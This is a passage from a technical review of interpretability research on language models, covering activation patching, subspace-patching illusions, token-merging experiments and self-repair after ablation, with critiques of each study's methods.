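No patch near layer 11 or 12 had any effect. The measure can therefore rank concepts by average depth, but it can't show that any of them is localised. Using only the top five layers hides the spread further, because even a concept with nearly equal effects at all 32 layers is represented by just five of them.

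Because the weights come from a softmax, the centre of gravity also depends on the scale of the effects. If layers 5 and 15 have effects of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the centre of gravity is 7.7. Doubling both effects changes the weights to 0.88 and 0.12 and moves the centre to 6.2, although the larger effect is still twice the smaller one. A concept can therefore appear to lie earlier simply because its patches have stronger effects.

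Almeida and colleagues checked their choice of five layers by repeating the calculation with three, seven and ten. The order of the concepts stayed very similar in nearly all cases, with correlations above 0.9. Trees in Llama-2-7B were again the main exception, at 0.64 to 0.72. The order therefore doesn't depend much on the number of layers used, but the check can't detect the problem in the first example, because the average of two distant clusters can be as stable as the average of one. Publishing the effect at each layer would be more informative.

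### From the word to the end of the prompt

Even if the effect of swapping a concept peaked within a few layers, those layers would not necessarily be where the model stores the concept, because a swap at a noun can work only until the relevant information has passed to later tokens.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) swapped one concept for another by copying a model's internal states from one prompt into a similar one about an actor. The first prompt was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". In OLMo-2-13B, an open model, the swap worked at the subject noun in early layers and at the last token in late layers.

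They also explain why a swap can change one word without disrupting the rest of the sentence. They approximate the hidden state as a sum of pairs, each binding a word to its role:

state ≈ W(linguist ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + student ⊗ object) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b are learned. Replacing the linguist with an actor changes only the first pair, so the difference between the two states is W((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject). Zhang and McCoy built patches from this formula instead of taking the replacement state from a second run. Across layers and token positions, the results correlated with those of ordinary patches at 0.9998. However, their sentences all follow one template, which made the roles easy to specify in advance.

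A translation experiment reveals more about what arrives at the last token, and when. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama 2 7B one prompt that asks for the Italian for "book" and another that asks for the Chinese for "lemon". They copied the state at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs of prompts:

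| Layer of the swap | What the model then produced |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as without the swap |
| 12 to about 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| About 16 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the copied state specifies the output language but not yet the concept. The model therefore seems to determine the language at this token first and the concept a few layers later. The two steps overlapped more in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B.

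Dumas and colleagues then swapped the states at the word to be translated, from a chosen layer upwards. The model produced "book" in Chinese, combining the concept from one prompt with the language of the other. This worked when the replacement began at any layer from 0 to 15. When it began later, the last token's states already contained the concept, so changing the original word no longer mattered.

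A similar deadline probably affects the cherry experiment. If the model reads a broad concept from its noun two layers later than a narrow one, patches for the broad concept will keep working two layers longer, and the broad concept's centre of gravity will rise. The measured order would then reflect when the model uses the two concepts, even if it stores them in the same place.

Dumas and colleagues ran the translation study mainly to find out whether languages share concepts. Suppose the state for a word is the sum of a concept vector *c* and a language vector. Averaging the states for the German, Dutch and Russian words for "book" then gives *c* plus the average of the three language vectors, which preserves the concept. If each language instead had its own unrelated vector for books, the average would be a blend that the model could not easily use. When they averaged states from prompts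 with five input languages, the probability of the right Chinese word rose. Averaging over five different prompts in the same language pair did not raise it, so the gain came from combining languages. Averaging over languages also helped in the other models they tested, including Llama 2 70B.

They also put averaged states into a prompt that asks for a definition. The model's definitions were about as similar to dictionary definitions as when it was given the word itself, or slightly more similar. This experiment runs the reverse-dictionary task backwards and shows that the state at a word's last token holds enough information for the model to define the word. However, they replaced the states at every layer, so the experiment doesn't show which layers matter.

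The averaging result shows that a shared component is sufficient for translation. It does not rule out a smaller component specific to each language, because averaging would tend to cancel it. The concepts were also simple, taken from a list of 200 things that can be drawn. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no direct equivalent in most languages.

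### Heads that work together

Almeida and colleagues also made swaps in single attention heads, replacing each head's value vector at the noun. This vector contains the information that the head can pass from that token to others. They counted a head as storing the noun if the swap's effect was more than three standard deviations above the median for that prompt. They calculated a second centre of gravity from the number of such heads in each layer.

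The results were inconsistent. The narrower concept came first in 0% to 80% of pairs, and the trend was significant in only 6 of the 18 combinations of model and category. Another test was whether a concept's heads lay earlier than its layers. The p-value was below 0.01 in 8 cases and above 0.999 in the other 10, so the difference ran strongly in opposite directions in the two groups.

They infer that models store concepts across heads rather than within single ones. They argue that if a single head held a concept, swapping its value vector should produce a clear effect and trend. But they acknowledge the counterargument that if several heads each encode the concept, swapping one should still have some effect, unless each head's share is too small to detect. They also suggest that knowledge may be harder to locate in smaller parts of a model.

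Inconsistent results are weak evidence for distributed storage, because a noisy measure would also produce them. For trees in Mistral-7B, so few heads passed the threshold that Almeida and colleagues could not check whether the result was stable. The two centres of gravity also use different weights, effect sizes for one and head counts for the other, so a difference between them may come from the formulas. Almeida and colleagues recommend swapping several heads at once, which would be a better test.

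Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, did this for the narrower problem of how a model assembles a word from several tokens. They took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token and split them in two. The model reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but it reconstructs "error" badly from "err" and "or". They measured success by the cosine similarity at layer 30 of 32 between the state at the last piece and the state for the intact word.

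They then copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful word into the failed one, and measured how much of the gap between the two this closed. For instance, copying one attention output raised the similarity to "poor" and other successful words from 0.44 to 0.69 on average, against 0.91 for the successful words themselves. That is 0.25 out of 0.47, or 53%. Over 6,000 pairs shared their last piece and over 6,000 shared their first, which separates the roles of attention and the MLP:

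| Component copied | Same last piece ("poor", "error") | Same first piece ("folder", "food") |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 1 | 53% | 1% |
| MLP output | 28% at best (layer 2) | 53% (layer 1) |

Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 1 is the second layer. When the first pieces differ, attention has to bring information about them to the last piece. When the first pieces are the same, attention brings nearly the same information in both runs, and the MLP produces the difference between the runs by combining that information with the last piece. What attention brings does not yet represent the word, since the vectors from the most important heads had an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 to the intact word's vector.

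In layer 1, swapping head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and swapping heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Swapping all three closed 39%, well above the 24% sum of those two results. Swapping only single heads would have missed much of this effect, which supports the objection to reading much into single-head results. But swapping the whole attention output closed 53%, and the three heads account for most of that, so in this case the effect is shared between heads but still localised to a few of them.

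Two controls support this result. Copying the same attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap. Busigin and Pinter also tried pairs of ordinary phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", to check that the effect was specific to assembling words. On a measure that suits both cases, the patch closed 6% of the gap for phrases and 51% for split words. After the patch, the split word also led to the same next token as the intact successful word in 28% of cases, up from 3.5%.

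The same two stages appeared in all twelve models tested, but at different depths. Six of the models represent token order with rotary encoding, which lets attention respond directly to the distance between two tokens. These models took one to five layers to close 80% of the gap. Five older models, which learn a separate vector for each position in the text, took five to ten layers.

Longer words also took more layers. In Llama 2 7B, words split into two tokens reached 80% by layer 2 and words split into six tokens by layer 6, with the middle tokens passing on information from the first. In the cherry experiment, the averaged state for a noun with several tokens may therefore not yet represent the whole word in the lowest layers.

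These results are about as localised as any for concepts, but they cover only how a model assembles a word from its tokens, not where it stores what it has learned about poverty or folders. The method also needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so Busigin and Pinter could not test rare or technical words that a model always splits into several tokens.

### Swapping only part of a state

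A hidden state contains much besides the concept under study. Some researchers therefore swap only the part along one direction or within a subspace. For a direction **v** of length 1, the patched state is

patched = old state + (projection of new state − projection of old state) × **v**

Researchers often find the direction **v** by training it to make the patch change the model's answer as much as possible. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching along such a direction can change the answer by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.

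Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. It turns an input *x* into the hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0, so the third carries all the information.

Suppose the old input is 1 and the new one is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two numbers, adds 2 to each of them and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had swapped the whole state. But the patch did not change the third number. It changed the second, which is 0 for every real input, by an amount that depends on the difference in the first, which the output ignores. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction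 holds the network's representation of *x*.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like Zhang and Nanda's about John and Mary. They swapped information about the order of the names in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. Swapping the whole MLP activation raised the model's preference for the right name by 8% rather than lowering it. Swapping one trained direction within the activation lowered the preference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. If the direction had worked through the model's usual pathway, removing that part would not have weakened the effect.

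MLPs are especially prone to this problem. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer. A trained direction there reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it. After they removed the part of the direction that could not directly affect the later heads that choose the name, it still reduced the preference by 127.5%.

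However, swapping the whole residual state reduced the preference by only 123.6%, less than the single direction did. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found the same pattern in *Whose Effect Is It?*, which tested six models of up to about 1 billion parameters with directions trained on tasks such as grammar, sentiment and facts about cities. The trained direction changed the output significantly more than the whole state did at 16,489 of 18,221 sites in the residual stream, where a site is one part of the sentence at one layer.

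Swapping part of the state can have a larger effect than swapping all of it, because the effects of parts at right angles add up, at least approximately, to the effect of the whole, and one of them can be negative. For example, suppose the swap changes the state by (1, 0) and the output is the sum of the state's two numbers. Swapping the whole state changes the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.21, and swapping the remaining part would change it by −0.21. The direction has a larger effect because it leaves out the part that lowers the output, and it need not represent the concept any better.

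The training goal determines how much of this excess appears. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of swapping the whole state, rather than to make the new answer as likely as possible, most of the excess disappeared. The original directions changed the output at 4,300 sites where swapping the whole state had no significant effect of the expected kind, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. Most of these changes were small, but a map of the model based only on trained directions could still show a concept in many places that the model does not normally pass it through.

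Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a reply to Makelov and colleagues in which Wu and others argue that such effects may reveal real causal structure latent in the model, rather than being illusions. A comparison with the whole state can't settle that disagreement, but it does separate what a direction can make a model do from what the model does with its own states. The experiments on cherries, translation and split words avoid this problem because they copied whole states or whole component outputs and trained no directions.

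For studies that do train directions, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend also measuring the effect of swapping the whole state at the same site and reporting the ratio of the two effects. If the direction changes the answer but the whole state does not, they advise against treating this as evidence that the model uses that site. They also recommend repeating the swap with the attention weights held fixed. In their six models, this removed about three quarters of the total effect at the sites where swapping the whole state had no effect, so much of that effect came from making later tokens attend to a site they would otherwise have largely ignored.

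## Merging the tokens of a word or phrase

A model often reads a word in several pieces. If its tokeniser splits "mammal" into "m", "amm" and "al", the concept starts out as three vectors, and none of the pieces means anything by itself. If some layer has combined the pieces into a stable unit, an experimenter should be able to replace the three vectors with one at that layer without changing the model's answer. If the answer changes, the model was presumably still using the pieces separately.

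In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) tested this prediction. Of the studies of this question, theirs claims most directly that models compose meaning throughout their layers rather than in particular ones.

### Constituent-aware pooling

They call the method constituent-aware pooling. The model runs normally up to a chosen layer. The experimenter then replaces the vectors of each multi-token word with a single vector, and the run continues with a shorter sequence. If the three vectors for "mammal" were (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 4), the four ways of merging them would give:

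| Method | Merged vector |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1, 2) |
| Sum | (3, 6) |
| Maximum, taken separately for each number | (2, 4) |
| Last token | (1, 4) |

After merging, a 12-token text that contains this word continues through the model as 10 tokens. The same procedure can merge whole phrases, which Aljaafari and colleagues found with an automatic parser.

They used three tasks based on WordNet, each with a single-token answer. The model had to complete a prompt consisting of a definition followed by "is called a", a word followed by "is a synonym of", or a word followed by "is a type of", where the answer is a hypernym. They report results before and after fine-tuning on the tasks for eight models from the GPT-2, Gemma, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters.

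They merged tokens only in items that the model had first answered correctly, so accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall, and every loss comes from the merging. Llama3-8B answered about a quarter of its 14,991 definitions correctly, leaving nearly 3,800 to test. GPT-2 small answered only 2.6% of its synonym items correctly, leaving about 200. Any disturbance will turn some borderline answers from right to wrong, but the test excludes items where it might turn a wrong answer right. A loss of a point or two is therefore weak evidence that the model needed the separate tokens.

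### What merging does to the answers

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the original models lost on definitions when the experimenters merged the tokens of each word at different relative depths:

| Model | Method | 1% | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Mean | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Llama3-8B | Last token | 100.0 | 94.6 | 60.4 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-2B | Mean | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
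| Gemma-2B | Last token | 98.5 | 88.5 | 62.7 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mean | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Last token | 14.9 | 17.9 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| GPT-2 large | Mean | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | Last token | 23.1 | 19.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 |

Summing gave similar results to averaging. Taking the maximum was usually more harmful, and Gemma-2B lost 98 points when it was done at 1% depth. Fine-tuning reduced that loss to 58 points but hardly changed Gemma-2B's loss from averaging at the same depth. In Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuning nearly halved the losses from averaging at 1% and 25% depth. The wrong answers were often related to the right ones. For example, after merging at layer 8, Qwen2.5-1.5B completed "lacking embellishment or ornamentation" with "ornament" instead of "plain".

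Aljaafari and colleagues conclude from these results that models work with separate tokens well into their middle layers and integrate meaning gradually over many layers. They also conclude that larger models are more fragile.

The losses on definitions look small partly because there was little to merge. Merging removed an average of 3% of the tokens in GPT-2 and Qwen, and about 10% in Llama and Gemma. If a 15-token prompt contains a multi-token word, merging removes at least one token, or 6.7%. If prompts were typically this long, an average of 3% would mean that at most 45% of them contained anything to merge. The average loss on the prompts that merging changed would then be at least twice the figure in the table.

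The other two tasks gave much larger losses. These are the figures for Llama3-8B with averaging:

| Task | Tokens removed | 1% | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word from definition | 10% | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Synonym | 21% | 99.9 | 83.5 | 50.6 | 10.0 |
| Hypernym | 28% | 100.0 | 77.0 | 24.4 | 4.5 |

A definition contains several words that can help the model guess the answer, while a synonym prompt has only one informative word. But the losses are too widespread to be explained entirely by words split into several tokens. In one published example, merging changed Gemma-2B's answer to '"voice" is a type of' from "sound" to "noise". Every word in this prompt is common enough to be a single token, so the procedure probably merged "voice" with its quotation marks. That would test whether the model can read a word blended with punctuation, which has little to do with how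 it combines the tokens of a word.

### Keeping only the last token

Many researchers assume that the last token of a word gathers the word's whole meaning. Aljaafari and colleagues think their last-token results challenge this assumption, and write that the losses on definitions exceed 90% in early layers across models. That is true of the Llama models and Gemma-2B, but the loss never exceeded 24 points in the GPT-2 and Qwen models.

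The near-total loss in Llama3-8B is suspicious. At 1% depth the model failed on 99.97% of definitions, so merging must have damaged practically every prompt, including those made up of common words. Merging also removed three times as large a share of tokens in Llama as in Qwen, although the two tokenisers should split English words about equally often. One explanation is that the procedure merged the first word with a special marker that Llama and Gemma, but not Qwen, place at the start of every text. Merging keeps only the last token, so it would have deleted this marker. Models often direct much of their attention to the marker, so losing it could disable the model on any definition. This is a conjecture, but repeating the test without merging the marker would show whether it is correct.

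The Qwen and GPT-2 results are easier to interpret. At 1% depth, the last token of a word has received little information from the earlier ones, so keeping only that token should do harm. At 25% depth, keeping only the last token still lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score by 17.9 points, compared with 8.6 for averaging. The earlier tokens therefore seem to contribute something at this depth that the last token lacks.

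In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) got more encouraging results from the last token. They took the last token's hidden state from words that Llama 2 7B's tokenizer splits into several tokens, and inserted it into a new prompt to have the model repeat the word. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the original word in about 64% of cases. For 77% of words, the hidden state from at least one layer worked.

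Kaplan and colleagues then used such states to give the model a single new token for each word, which is close to a permanent merge at the input. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token of Wikipedia text was 51.9%, almost the same as the original 52.2%. When they built the new tokens by averaging the vectors of the pieces before the first layer, accuracy fell to 47.3%. One composed vector can therefore replace several tokens with little loss of accuracy. However, they left out the words that the model could not repeat, took each remaining word's state from the earliest layer that let the model repeat it, and adjusted the new vectors with a short round of training. Constituent-aware pooling treats all words alike at one layer and adjusts nothing, so it is a harsher test.

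### Is the damage specific to words?

A merged vector is unlike anything the model met in training, so merging could do harm even if the model had composed the word perfectly. Aljaafari and colleagues ran three controls to rule this out, using fine-tuned models on the definition task. In one, they rescaled each merged vector to its original length. In another, they merged random groups of tokens instead of words. In the third, they repeated the merged vector at every position of the word, so that the sequence did not get shorter. The table gives the accuracy that remained, averaged over the four ways of merging:

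| Model and depth | Words merged | Length preserved | Random groups | Merged vector repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 25% | 67.4% | 58.5% | 23.8% | 21.2% |
| Gemma-2B, 75% | 80.5% | 80.0% | 48.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama3-3B, 25% | 68.9% | 67.1% | 39.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama3-3B, 75% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 77.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 large, 25% | 92.3% | 95.0% | 37.0% | 9.7% |
| GPT-2 large, 75% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 77.9% | 6.2% |

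If merging lowered accuracy by changing the length of the vectors, resetting them to their original length should restore accuracy. Doing so made little difference in five of the six cases, but in Gemma-2B at 25% depth it lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, well over the 3 points that Aljaafari and colleagues give as the size of the effect. This exception shows that Gemma is sensitive to vector length at that depth, but it doesn't suggest that length caused the original loss of accuracy.

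A vector of normal length can still point in an abnormal direction. For example, the mean of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which becomes (0.71, 0.71) when rescaled to length 1, and neither original vector pointed in that direction. This control therefore rules out only abnormal length, which probably matters less than abnormal direction because each sublayer rescales the vectors it reads.

Random grouping was worse than merging words in every case, by 8 to 55 points. Aljaafari and colleagues say this confirms that the damage reflects linguistic structure and not abnormal activations. But it also counts somewhat against their main claim. If merging "m", "amm" and "al" does less damage than merging unrelated tokens, that is evidence that the model represents the pieces of a word as a unit, at least to some extent, at a quarter of its depth.

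The size of the difference is harder to trust, because the random groups may not have matched the words in number or size. With random groups, GPT-2 large failed on 63% of the definitions at 25% depth. If at most 45% of prompts contained a multi-token word, matched groups could not have caused this many failures. The random groups probably merged more tokens, and they may have included the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. A better control would merge the same number of neighbouring tokens across a word boundary, such as the end of "mammal" and the word after it.

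The third control, which repeated a word's merged vector, did the most damage. GPT-2 large kept 9.7% of its accuracy, compared with 92.3% when the word was merged without repetition. Both interventions remove exactly the same features, so the extra damage must come from the repetition, not from the loss of the fine-grained features that Aljaafari and colleagues infer models rely on, which are spread over the tokens of a word. Copies of a vector can distort attention, for instance. If a word and its neighbour are equally relevant to a later token, each gets half of that token's attention, but three identical copies of the word would get three quarters between them. Repetition should not affect prompts without multi-token words, though, so an accuracy below 10% suggests that this control changed something else as well.

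### Merging phrases

Merging phrases bears more directly on where a model composes the meaning of a definition, since composing a definition mostly involves combining whole words. It also reduced performance far more than merging the tokens of single words did. Qwen2.5-3B lost 94 points when each phrase was averaged at 1% depth, 90 at 25%, 75 at 75% and 62 at the last layer. Aljaafari and colleagues left out the phrase results for Llama and Gemma because those models' performance had collapsed.

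They argue that such a merge should barely affect a model with human-like syntax inside one layer. This is a demanding requirement. They checked the parser's accuracy on the largest phrases in a sentence, and it was about 96%. If they also merged phrases of this size, much of a definition would have to fit into one or two vectors. A model can represent a phrase reliably without storing it all at one position, because attention lets later tokens read from several positions at once.

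At the last layer, the losses have a simpler cause:

| Model | Loss from averaging phrases at the last layer | Loss from keeping each phrase's last token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 24.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.2 | 2.4 |

The prompt ends with "is called a", which a parser would probably treat as part of a phrase. Averaging then blends the state about to produce the answer with the states of other words, while last-token merging leaves it intact. The difference of 22 to 60 points therefore probably reflects damage to the finished answer rather than the model still composing phrases in its last layer. The same blending must contribute to the drops at 75% depth, where averaging lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score by 75 points and last-token merging lowered it by 40.

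### The theory of delayed integration

Aljaafari and colleagues explain their results with information theory. The uncertainty about the next word *Y* is written H(Y), and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows a layer's hidden states *R*. The difference between them is the mutual information, or how much the states reveal about the word:

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

Their argument has five steps:

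1. Training rewards the model for making the states of the *last* layer informative about *Y*. It does not directly reward earlier layers for this.
2. For three layers p < q < r, the states at *r* cannot reveal more about those at *p* than the states at *q* do: I(R_p; R_r) ≤ I(R_p; R_q).
3. Merging two tokens does little harm if they share a lot of information, because they are then largely redundant.
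4. Tokenisers minimise the redundancy between neighbouring tokens, so merging neighbours loses information.
5. The model therefore has to combine tokens over many layers, and has an incentive to delay doing so.

Step 1 is a fair description of training, although the training signal reaches the earlier layers too. Step 2 is the data processing inequality, a theorem that holds here because each layer computes its states only from those of the layer before. It limits only how much information is kept from layer to layer, and would hold even if the model assembled every word in its first layer, or had random weights and assembled nothing. An earlier version of the study, *Interpreting token compositionality in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2024), stated the inequality the other way round and drew the same conclusion about delay, so the inequality can't be what supports that conclusion.

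Step 3 is not true in general, because how much information a merge destroys depends on how the vectors are arranged as well as on how much information they share. Suppose one piece of a word has the vector (s, 0) and the other (−s, 0), where s is 1 or −1. Either vector determines the other, but their mean is always (0, 0), so averaging destroys all the information. If the vectors are instead (a, 0) and (0, b), with *a* and *b* unrelated, they share no information, but both can be recovered from their sum, (a, b).

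Step 4 is an assumption about tokenisers that conflicts with the reason for the experiment. Aljaafari and colleagues start from the intuition that the pieces of a word share significant information, so merging them should do little harm. A common type of tokeniser repeatedly joins frequent pairs of neighbouring tokens, which removes some redundancy but far from all of it. For example, a reader who has seen "m" and "amm" can easily guess "al".

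The first four steps do not establish the fifth. If neighbouring tokens share little information, the model needs some computation to combine them, but that could take one layer or twenty. Combining them early also has an advantage, since later layers can use what the model has learned about mammals only once earlier layers have identified the word. Busigin and Pinter's split-word experiments suggest that models with rotary encoding do most of this assembly in their first few layers. In Llama 2 7B, zeroing any single MLP output after layer 3 hardly affected the assembled word.

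*CARMA* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas) turns the theory into a training method that regularises mutual information and keeps representations stable across layers. The theory predicts that more redundant tokens should be safer to merge, so merging tokens in models trained with and without the mutual-information regularisation would test it more directly.

### Early damage and late robustness

Merging does less harm in later layers than in early ones. The main inference drawn from this pattern is that the model composes meaning gradually across its depth, but a model that composes all its words in the first few layers would show the same pattern. Merging at 1% depth would come before that model had joined the pieces of a word, and merging at 25% would come after it had finished.

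For Llama3-8B on definitions, this second account fits at least as well. The loss from averaging falls from 25.0 points at 1% depth to 1.8 at the last layer, and over four fifths of that decline happens by 25% depth. Gradual composition should produce a slower decline. The table has no values between 1% and 25%, so the loss could fall sharply within two or three layers or steadily over eight.

Other results fit early composition less well. Gemma-2B lost more at 75% depth than at 25%, and Llama3-8B still lost half its synonyms at 75%. However, averaging can damage a word the model has already composed. If the last token holds the finished word as (0, 6) and the first token still holds (6, 0), their mean is (3, 3), which points halfway between them. Damage from averaging therefore doesn't prove that composition is unfinished. The synonym result may mainly show that the model still uses the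 word at that depth.

The small losses in late layers are no easier to interpret, because by then the model may have stopped using the tokens that the experimenters merged. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, replaced the hidden states of every token except the last with random vectors of the same length. When they did this in about the top 30% of layers, three models could still name the capitals of countries as well as before. The models also still answered "Rome" when the state for "Italy" was replaced with the one for "France" in the top third of layers.

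If a model can still answer after its earlier tokens are replaced with noise, its ability to answer after a merge is not evidence that those tokens formed a unit. The layer at which the model can tolerate this noise varies with the task. On simple arithmetic, random vectors were harmless only in the top tenth of the layers, and on questions about a paragraph of text, two of the three models never fully recovered. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found an earlier point for arithmetic using a gentler intervention, which replaced one token's state at a time with an average over many texts. In Llama 3.1 8B, this had little effect in the second half of the model.

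Merging is therefore informative only between the layer where the model could have assembled the word and the layer where it stops using the word's tokens. To find the end of this range for definitions, an experimenter could replace the same tokens with uninformative vectors at each layer and compare the losses. Of the four depths in the tables, 25% is the most likely to fall inside the range. At that depth, averaging lowered Llama3-8B's score on definitions by only 5.9 points, and merging words did less harm than merging random groups in all three models that had this control. But keeping only the last token lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score twice as much as averaging did. These results are compatible with a model that assembles words early but keeps part of the result at more than one token. In such a model, a word would be distributed over positions even though its composition was not distributed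 over layers.

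## Skipping layers and finding alternative routes

Removing parts one at a time can make a necessary function look unimportant, because another part may still perform it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) distinguishes two cases. Both parts may be active from the start, or the second may act only when the first fails. Testing sets of parts could address this, but a model with 32 layers has over four billion sets of layers, which is too many to test exhaustively.

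### Self-repair

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across a case of this in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences about John and Mary, in which three attention heads copy the right name to the end. To check that they had not missed any similar heads, they disabled all three together. The logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the name. They identified eight of these, which they called backup heads. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks that still work without them.

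McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model trained without dropout. Using 1,209 prompts about facts, they compared how much each layer's output directly added to the answer's logit with how far the logit fell when they replaced that output with one from another prompt. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because later layers may also depend on the output, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the answer. Late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the most likely answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the reduction in the logit.

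Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads while models from several families processed ordinary text. Later parts again compensated, but incompletely and by amounts that varied greatly between tokens. Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation alone. Before computing the logits, a model divides the final hidden state by a number proportional to the state's length. Removing a head usually makes the state shorter, so the division enlarges whatever remains. Suppose the state has length 10 and a score of 40 for the answer, which gives a logit of 4. Removing a head lowers the score to 36 and the length to 9.5, so the logit is 3.79 instead of the 3.6 it would be if the length were still 10. Normalisation has recovered nearly half the loss, although no other part of the model has changed what it does.

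### Backups and counterweights

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three original heads in GPT-2 Small lowered the correct name's lead from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

They also proved that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from a part that does nothing. They therefore measure each head's importance twice, once with the original heads present and once with them removed, and rank the heads by how much their importance grows. This ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

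Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some later parts always oppose an earlier part in proportion to its signal, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and a later part subtracts a third of whatever the first adds, for a total of 2. Removing the first part lowers the total by 2 instead of 3, because the later part's contribution rises from −1 to 0. The model can therefore appear to repair itself even though the later part follows the same rule throughout and nothing new switches on.

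The experiment used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge factual statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for over half of the verdict. The experiment weakened and reversed the signal from these neurons in steps, rather than deleting it. A reserve that switches on when the signal weakens should do nothing at first and then respond abruptly. But 68 of the 81 later neurons and directions examined responded roughly linearly, and 52 of these worked against the key neurons. Seven of the ten GPT-2 heads that could be tested also responded linearly. The evidence covers few tasks, and the 81 candidates were selected because they promoted or suppressed words related to truth, so the share of all neurons that work against the key ones could be very different.

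Both kinds of compensation may occur together. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed ten name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL, and the rest of the model offset 0.97 logits of the loss. Heads that normally suppress the name accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing it less. All the other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51, and normalisation for most of the rest. The 0.51 is a net figure, so it could include further counterweights as well as true backups. Repair also differs between models. Pythia-410M recovered all of a 0.5-logit loss, but about 0.38 logits of a loss that size remained in Pythia-12B.

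Layers often oppose each other even when none has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of the seven model families examined, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, so if the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The correction also grew and shrank with the earlier layer's contribution, so removing a layer should also remove some of the next layer's correction.

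If a model's answer survives the removal of a part, that is weak evidence that the model has distributed the underlying concept. The model may have a backup head that can copy the name, which is a second place where it performs the same function. But the answer may also survive because a component that normally suppresses it now does so less, and that component holds no second copy of anything.

### The route to "German"

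Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for alternative routes through whole layers. They tested facts about named entities, such as people and companies, rather than dictionary definitions. For each of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they used 2,000 prompts that the model completed correctly with a single token. One was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

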